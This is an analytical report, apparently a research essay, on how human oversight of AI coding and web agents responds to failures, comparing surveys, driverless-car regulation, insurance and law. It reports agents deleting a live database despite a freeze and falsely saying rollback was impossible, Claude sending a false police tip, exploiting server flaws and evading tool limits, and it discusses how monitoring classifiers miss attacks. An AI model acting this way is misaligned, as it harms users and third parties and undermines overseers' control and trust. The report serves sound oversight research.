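In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had put a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. He recovered the data himself, although *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor,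 calls the loss permanent.

The freeze was evidently only an instruction that the product did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback tools and add a mode for planning without changing the code. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

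Only the planning mode gives the agent less freedom, and customers choose whether to use it. The other changes limit the damage an agent can do, which is a good reason to watch it less. Suppose that keeping live data out of reach cuts the loss from an uncaught failure from $10,000 to $200. In the break-even model, checking then costs more than it saves at any failure rate below 10%, up from 0.2% before. An agent that fails in 5% of runs would have been far too risky to leave alone before the accident but would be safe enough now, even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

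In September 2025, less than two months after the deletion, Replit launched Agent 3, a more autonomous version of its agent that it advertised as able to work by itself for up to 200 minutes. There is no sign that use fell. Replit announced the same month that its annualised revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in under a year. Growth that fast could hide a brief drop in use, however, and revenue doesn't measure how closely customers watch the agent.

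Lemkin told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" even if he had known more about AI's failings, but that he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database. He seems to have learned from the accident to check an agent's reports, but not necessarily to supervise its commands.

### A false murder tip from Claude

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact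 minimal.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

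The tip was dated 18 July, but Philadelphia police learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam. For 81 days, the police did not know that an agent had failed, so they could not have pressed anyone to restrict it.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also said it was changing how it trains Claude. The internet ban comes close to tying autonomy to reliability, since Anthropic will restore access only after a test. But the test measures the monitoring (d in the break-even model), so Anthropic could restore access even if the agent fails as often as before.

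Anthropic had already tightened its evaluations after more serious cybersecurity incidents that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping entirely.

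None of this restricted customers. On 22 October, 13 days after the disclosure, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps. Anthropic therefore reduced its agents' freedom in its own tests and expanded it for customers in the same month. These decisions may be consistent, because auto mode has a classifier that reviews actions before they happen. There is no public evidence that customers used Claude less or supervised it more closely after the disclosure. Finding out would require Anthropic to publish the weekly share of sessions in each permission mode before and after 9 October.

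### What firms say they allow

Employers may react to failures even if individual users don't. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys companies on whether they already allow certain production changes based on automated tests, without human review, or are engineering their systems to allow this within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share doing either fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives the June result.

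| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Allow unreviewed changes or are building towards it | An agent or AI feature passed the firm's tests, then failed customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The figures for August cover slightly different groups. The 56% excludes the 16% of respondents whose organisations deploy no autonomous agents. Including them lowers the figure to 47%. The 61% covers only organisations that test their agents before deployment.

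If the samples were random, a fall of 19 points would be too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 31 points at best. But VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger proportion in August can't explain the drop.

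The two groups may also have differed in other ways, though. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools apparently rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely change tools that quickly. July may also have been unusual, because the 10-point difference between June and August could easily be due to chance. The share of firms that already allowed unreviewed changes was 34% in June and 32% in August, so the difference between those months is mostly in firms' plans. Firms may have postponed some plans for autonomy while keeping most of the autonomy they had already granted.

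Even if the fall was real, falling reliability may not have caused it. More respondents reported failures in August, which fits the reliability explanation. But VentureBeat's July survey, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, found that firms whose agents had failed customers trusted automated tests less than other firms did, yet were moving towards autonomy faster. The headline of Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) gives 85% as the share of these firms that were removing human review. If that figure and the overall 75% cover the same 108 firms, the share among the others was about 65%.

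This resembles the link between individual developers' knowledge of incidents and their approval of actions without close review, and it has similar problems as evidence. Firms that use more agents have more chances to see one fail. If each agent has a 5% chance of a visible failure in a year, a firm with 20 agents has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Firms with more agents are probably also keener on autonomy, so failures and autonomy would be correlated even if no firm reacted to a failure.

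*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports another survey, in which 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. An executive at Illumio, which sells software that limits what computer systems can reach, interprets the results in the article, so Illumio may well have paid for the survey.

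One such action is enough for an organisation to count towards the 70%, so the figure doesn't mean most agents run unattended. Only about three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work, close to VentureBeat's 32%.

More worryingly, only 49% said they could see and audit every action their agents take, so at least 21% must have dropped some approvals without being able to audit everything. These organisations can't count their agents' failures properly, so they can't tie autonomy to a failure rate. Some 62% also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The Illumio executive, Raghu Nandakumara, thinks that organisations mean to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely do, because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. His company would profit from such restrictions, but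 he states the usefulness explanation clearly.

Business leaders reported more caution in earlier surveys. In July 2025 Harvard Business Review's research service surveyed 603 leaders, with funding from the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2025) reports that 39% restricted agents to supervised uses or less important processes. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, paid for a survey of 919 leaders at large companies in November and December 2025, according to APMdigest. Those leaders estimated that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether human review declined between 2025 and 2026. Reviewers may also be approving decisions without reading them.

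### Driverless cars need permission

A developer can leave a coding agent unattended by changing one setting, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, needs permits from California to carry passengers there without a driver. Strangers also bear much of the risk from driverless cars, which can hit pedestrians and motorists who never agreed to share the road with them.

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports. This is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million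 miles, roughly the US average at the time. This is another application of the 3/n rule, and Waymo has only recently driven about that far.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, but it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By 30 November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the company had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them.

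The freeway ban reduced autonomy without anyone having to persuade individual passengers, and only on the kind of road where the cars had failed. Neither accident with a software agent reduced autonomy this way, and permissions that cover a coding agent's whole session can't restrict only the kind of task that went wrong.

But California was reacting to a conspicuous failure rather than a measured failure rate. A good average safety record on city streets is weak evidence of safety at freeway construction sites, so the ban may well have been sensible. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, however, a ban that sends passengers back to ordinary taxis could cause more injuries than it prevents. Regulators can be as unforgiving of visible machine errors as participants in experiments on algorithm aversion.

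A crash and the regulators' response to it can end a company's driverless service for good. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. Cruise therefore lost its permits partly over a failure to share data, which a crash rate does not measure.

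### Driver assistance leaves the choice to drivers

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise them at all times. In practice, drivers decide how closely to watch, much as developers do with a coding agent.

Many drivers relax after using driver assistance for a while. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues gave volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. The ten people who drove a Volvo with automatic steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. This is a very small sample, but the system didn't change during the month, so the drivers can't have been responding to a better one. They may have learned where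 it worked well, or they may have just got used to it.

Product design also seems to matter. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 owners of three systems that all required constant attention. Among regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% with Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which could suggest that they didn't need to watch the road. Differences in reliability could explain some of the gap, but none of the three systems was good enough to drive unsupervised. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, ran the survey and took part in the Volvo study.

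Regulators can still intervene after cars are on the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because the regulator concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more alerts. Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because of crashes after the recall. Making millions of drivers pay attention is apparently much harder than keeping one company's cars off a freeway.

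### Law and insurance for software agents

No rule in force in the EU or the United States appears to require that a general-purpose software agent's measured failure rate be below a set limit before people can run it unattended. Some rules require human involvement, but whether they apply depends on what the AI system is for and whom it affects.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The Act counts a system as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, so a coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it runs commands without approval.

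Other parts of the Act come closer to setting a failure rate. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and Article 15 requires them to declare how accurate the systems are. But the Act only requires that the thresholds suit each system's purpose. It doesn't link them to human approval, so a provider must still design for oversight even if it shows that its system fails in fewer than 1% of cases.

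Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 on either timetable.

The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but none for a low error rate. The law could stop a company from letting an agent reject loan applications unattended, but it generally wouldn't apply to an agent deleting a database.

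Britain has gone further for cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once the authorities approve a car under the Act, the person in the driving seat will generally not be liable for how it drives itself. The full system is not yet in force, and there is no equivalent for software agents.

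Insurers could make autonomy depend on reliability by charging more for agents that fail often, but some are excluding the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that adopts a full exclusion refuses the claim however reliable the agent was, so the policyholder gets no discount for choosing a more reliable one. Having to bear the loss may still encourage policyholders to be cautious.

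A few insurance policies depend on measured performance. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, would assess an AI system and cover some losses if it later performed worse than expected. One example was a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy gives insurers good reason to measure failures and charge accordingly. But the policy covers a decline from the starting level, so a system that performed poorly from the beginning could qualify if the insurer accepted the risk. The policy also doesn't by itself determine which actions need a person's approval.

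### Conditions that make autonomy follow reliability

Visible failures help tie autonomy to reliability, but they clearly aren't enough. Replit's accident was very public, yet the company soon sold an agent that worked alone for longer. Visibility matters most when someone can see failures that would otherwise go unrecorded. Highway patrol officers noticed a car trying to get around them, whereas nobody at the Philadelphia police recognised that the false tip came from an AI agent.

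Liability can help tie autonomy to reliability when the person who decides how closely to watch an agent also pays for the damage it causes. When a developer skips a check, colleagues or customers often bear the loss. Nandakumara argues that regulators and courts hold the organisation that deployed an agent responsible. If so, employers would have more reason than their developers to insist on checks. Yet many drivers who use Autopilot look away from the road, even though they risk their own lives and legal responsibility for a crash.

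One reason is that drivers learn mostly from their own trips. Someone who drives 12,000 miles without a crash can be 95% confident only that the system crashes less than once every 4,000 miles, which would still be a very poor record. Data pooled from many drivers can reveal much rarer failures. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes that involve driverless cars or driver-assistance systems. Vendors of coding agents hold even more detailed records of ordinary use, but no comparable public record shows how many runs per million cause serious damage.

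Regulators collect crash reports on both driverless cars and driver assistance, but data alone don't restrict use. A driverless car can't carry passengers in California without a permit, while a driver using assistance can stop watching the road at any moment. This suggests that requiring outside approval matters a great deal, although the two technologies differ in many other ways. Whoever grants approval also needs good data, or they will react only to the failures that attract attention.

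An employer could tie software agents' autonomy to their reliability without a new law. It could log every action, have people check a random sample of runs, and allow unattended work only on types of task whose estimated loss stayed below a limit. If a new model did worse on some types of task, the employer could withdraw permission only for those. About half of the organisations in the October survey would first need a way to audit everything their agents do.

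## When is oversight likely to erode?

An employer who used estimated losses to decide which jobs an agent could do unattended would allow a $200 job years before a $10,000 one. Users who respond to an agent's usefulness, or who keep the product's default setting, would start leaving these jobs unattended at very different times than that employer would.

### When checks would stop under each explanation

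Suppose an agent fails in 20% of runs today and its failure rate halves every six months on both jobs. As in the break-even model, a check costs $10 of a developer's time and catches half of all failures. The model then gives these dates for the end of checking:

| Who decides | $200 job | $10,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| A careful user with time to spare | After 6 months | After 40 months |
| A careful user with a queue of tasks worth $60 each | After 9 days | After 32 months |
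| A careful user with a queue of tasks worth $120 each | At once | After 26 months |
| A user who keeps the product's default | On the vendor's date | On the vendor's date |

If people follow reliability, the serious job keeps its checks for almost three years longer than the minor one. If they follow perceived usefulness, both jobs lose their checks sooner, but still far apart. If they follow a default, both lose them at the same time. The gap between when risky and harmless work lose their checks is therefore better evidence of the cause than the overall share of unattended runs.

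Users may become less attentive when checking an agent's work before they change any settings. If checks came to catch only a quarter of failures, the user with time to spare would have reason to stop checking the $200 job today instead of in six months, and stopping would remove little oversight.

Vendors can change default settings later than planned. On 7 August, Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise customers and cloud platforms within about a month. On 22 October, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. Administrators can also set one mode for everybody or turn auto mode off, so in a large firm one person in the IT department may decide when the change takes effect.

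Anthropic suggests that trust in agents may develop more slowly outside software. Anyone can run code to see whether it works, but checking a legal or medical document may take as much expertise as writing it, which could well delay adoption. Once people have adopted an agent, though, they have the most reason to drop expensive checks. If checking the $10,000 job cost $86, the average for an expert review in OpenAI's GDPval study, the break-even failure rate would be 1.7% instead of 0.2%, and the agent in the table would reach it after 21 months instead of 40. Law firms may therefore start using agents later than software firms but stop checking them sooner.

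### Fewer failures per run, more failures in total

The total damage from agents also depends on how many runs there are. A thousand unattended runs at a 4% failure rate produce 40 failures on average. Ten thousand at 1% produce 100, although each run is only a quarter as likely to fail.

If N is the number of unattended runs and q the failure rate, the expected number of failures is Nq. Going from N₁ runs at q₁ to N₂ runs at q₂ therefore increases the number of failures when

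N₂/N₁ > q₁/q₂

The number of failures rises whenever unattended runs grow by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the example, runs grew tenfold and the failure rate fell fourfold.

Severity and detection enter as two more factors. If people catch a share d of failures in time and each of the others costs L, the expected harm is

H = Nq(1 − d)L

Suppose people check an agent's first thousand runs and catch half of the 40 failures. The other 20 cost $200 each, so the harm is $4,000. Later the agent fails a quarter as often, but nobody checks its runs, and users have moved on to jobs where a failure costs $400. Ten thousand runs now produce 100 failures and $40,000 of harm. The harm has grown tenfold despite the lower failure rate, because there are ten times as many runs, twice the share of failures gets through, and each one costs twice as much (10 × ¼ × 2 × 2).

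Public data are too limited to show whether the total number of failures in unattended runs is rising or falling. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If unattended runs had only doubled too, halving the failure rate would have kept the number of failures constant. The cheating rate reported by Gray Swan fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, which would offset 3.4 times as many runs. But the GitHub figure counts each project once, however often its agents run, and doesn't separate attended from unattended work.

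Growth in use matters even more when a single failure would be a disaster. If each run has a one in 100,000 chance of ruining a shared system, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 10,000 runs will ruin it. If the risk per run falls to one in a million but the number of runs grows to a million, the chance rises to about 63%.

A rising total number of failures doesn't by itself mean that people should use agents less. The ten thousand runs also produce 9,900 successes, compared with 960 from the first thousand. If people doing the same work by hand would have failed 2% of the time, the agents have prevented 100 failures. This comparison doesn't apply to tasks that nobody would have done without an agent, and the successes don't help people who bear the losses without sharing the gains. The total also matters when repair capacity is limited, since a team that can fix 40 broken projects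 a month may not be able to fix 100.

### Do agents deserve more freedom than they get?

How fast unattended use grows depends partly on whether people now give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Anthropic thinks they do, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Its argument relies partly on run lengths, which kept growing between model releases. On its public API, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and very few actions seemed irreversible, so there may be plenty of low-risk work that people could supervise less closely.

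A sceptic would see the gap between what agents can do and what people allow as sensible caution. METR's estimates come from an idealised setting where mistakes have no real consequences. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original comparison succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were the most like real work. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still do better on tidy work than on messy work. Princeton's reliability team also found this difference, with barely any gains on open-ended tasks.

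In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

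Much of this dispute depends on what success rate a job needs. An agent that succeeds half the time on a five-hour task is useful if a person can discard the failed attempts, but unacceptable if one failure deletes customer records. Anthropic could therefore be right about reversible work and the sceptic right about the rest. Another possibility is that most turns are short because most jobs, such as moving a button, are too small to need five hours of autonomy.

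The two views lead to different expectations for 2027. If agents have unused capacity, unattended work should keep growing even in months without a new model, serious failures per run shouldn't rise, and few people should go back to manual approval. If caution explains the gap, people who give agents longer jobs should see more failures and pull back, and most of the growth should come from work that is easy to undo. Sandle (2026), in *Fully autonomous AI hits reality*, expects something close to the second outcome, a year of "graduated autonomy" in which companies tighten controls, automate selectively and keep people supervising.

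Growth in unattended use won't be enough to show which view is right, because making auto mode the default will produce some growth on either view. A better test would look at people who had never chosen a permission mode and compare how often their sessions caused serious harm before and after 14 August. Anthropic could run this comparison, allowing for the new model it had released three weeks earlier. A flat or falling rate would support the overhang explanation.

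### Forecasts that have come due

Few published forecasts are about how much people will let agents do alone, and even fewer have a deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) tracks one from January 2025, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.

The first part of Altman's forecast came true, at least in software, where 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents in 2025. The second part is doubtful, because the 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft dates from early 2026 and covers only engineers who chose to adopt the tools. The word "might" also makes the forecast almost impossible to get wrong. The annual *State of AI Report* sensibly grades such predictions on all their conditions, not just the easiest, and by that rule Altman was partly right. The report graded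 its own ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

Anthropic planned to switch Enterprise customers within a month but was at least six weeks late. In its February study, it also predicted that the interruption rate would level off and that agents combining high risk with high autonomy would become more common. It gave no dates and has published no comparable figures since, so neither prediction can be checked.

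In VentureBeat's June survey, 34% of firms already allowed certain production changes without human review, and about as many again were working towards it within a year. If they all follow through, the share will reach 66% by mid-2027. Plans like these can fail, though. According to an Ars Technica report that the Ledger summarises, Meta abandoned an "AI-native" reorganisation that would have cut some teams by 60%. The report also described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

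Longer-range forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for instance, expects that in 2028 an AI will be able to take over an AI company's coding. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* predicts artificial general intelligence in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction unambiguously.

### What if agents are safe mainly because they are weak?

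In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe.

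METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

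A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a capable model would try, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop the attempt. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. If people also watch their agents less, so that 80% of attempts get through, the risk reaches 4%. Oversight alone would then have to stop 98% of attempts to bring the risk back to 0.1%.

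A user who gives a more capable agent more freedom removes checks just as the agent's limited ability stops protecting against harm. This may be a reasonable choice, since the better agent fails less often at ordinary work. But a low failure rate on database migrations is weak evidence about whether a model would misuse access to a company's servers.

More capable models might also follow instructions better and make better monitors, so the other two probabilities could fall. Besides citing limited ability, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. METR objected that the evidence for claims of this kind wasn't good enough to be confident in them.

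People who trust AI agents because the agents' abilities are limited may not notice when that stops being a good reason. In November, METR again found the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Kinniment and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

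### Does replacing human approval count as erosion?

A classifier that takes over approvals can weaken a person's oversight and still prevent more harm, as Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands suggests.

Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person answering their sixtieth permission prompt of the day might well have approved them.

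Outside tests give a more mixed picture. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs tried 72 ways of hijacking the agent, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, so the test is little evidence that the classifier works.

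An automated check can also fail without anyone noticing. The August risk assessment disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that guards against chemical and biological misuse. AISI warns that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. That applies even when the monitor is an AI, which typically reads an agent's reasoning text as well as its actions. Claude Code's classifier isn't shown the agent's explanations, so it should depend less on whether they are honest, though it can still misjudge an action.

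Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can step in when needed. This is reasonable, since people catch few problems when asked to approve actions. But it requires someone who is able to step in, and there may be nobody when an agent works through the night under a classifier's supervision.

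The case that reversible actions preserve oversight is stronger, because oversight includes the ability to undo mistakes. But reversibility helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Philadelphia police took 81 days to learn about Claude's false tip. A company that keeps each backup for 30 days couldn't use one to undo an error discovered that late.

Audits can catch failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a small audit finds rare ones slowly. Suppose a company makes 10,000 unattended runs a month, one in a thousand fails in a particular way, and staff audit a random 1% of runs and recognise half the failures they see. They will find one such failure every 20 months on average, and about 200 will have happened in that time. Auditing the riskiest runs instead would find failures faster, provided the company knows which runs are risky. It would still need some random audits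 to catch failures it didn't expect.

A developer who replaces unread prompts with a classifier, tested backups and regular audits seems to have lost almost no oversight. One who switches on the classifier and changes nothing else may also have fewer accidents at first, but this should still count as erosion, because the developer now depends on a check whose failures nobody is looking for.

### Early warnings

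The most direct warning would come from the share of runs that are unattended at each level of severity. Anthropic already has a harm scale from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, such as leaking a company's entire source code. Vendors could use a similar scale to rate the damage each session could have done. If the unattended share rose from 40% to 80% at the bottom of the scale and stayed at 5% at the top, people would be loosening control where mistakes would do little harm. A rise at the top in the same week as a new default would be much more worrying.

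Companies can test whether the remaining checks work by planting errors, and they should do this for classifiers and auditors as well as for people. About 100 harmless fake dangers are enough to estimate a detection rate to within ten percentage points, and repeating the test every few months would reveal a decline that wouldn't be visible in approval counts. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a rogue agent, and can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

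The longer a failure goes undiscovered, the more harm it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed others, and a fourth, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

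Average discovery times can look shorter than they are. If a company considers only the failures of the past three months, every one it knows about took less than three months to find, and those that take longer aren't in the data yet. Companies should group failures by the month in which they happened and update each month's figures as more failures are found.

Tracking when organisations withdraw permissions from AI agents shows whether those organisations act on bad news. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI stopped allowing internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests after Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. A count of such restrictions is hard to interpret without the number of serious incidents, because a year with few restrictions could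 mean that agents behaved well or that nobody responded to incidents. It would also help to record how long each restriction lasts and what evidence persuaded the company to lift it.
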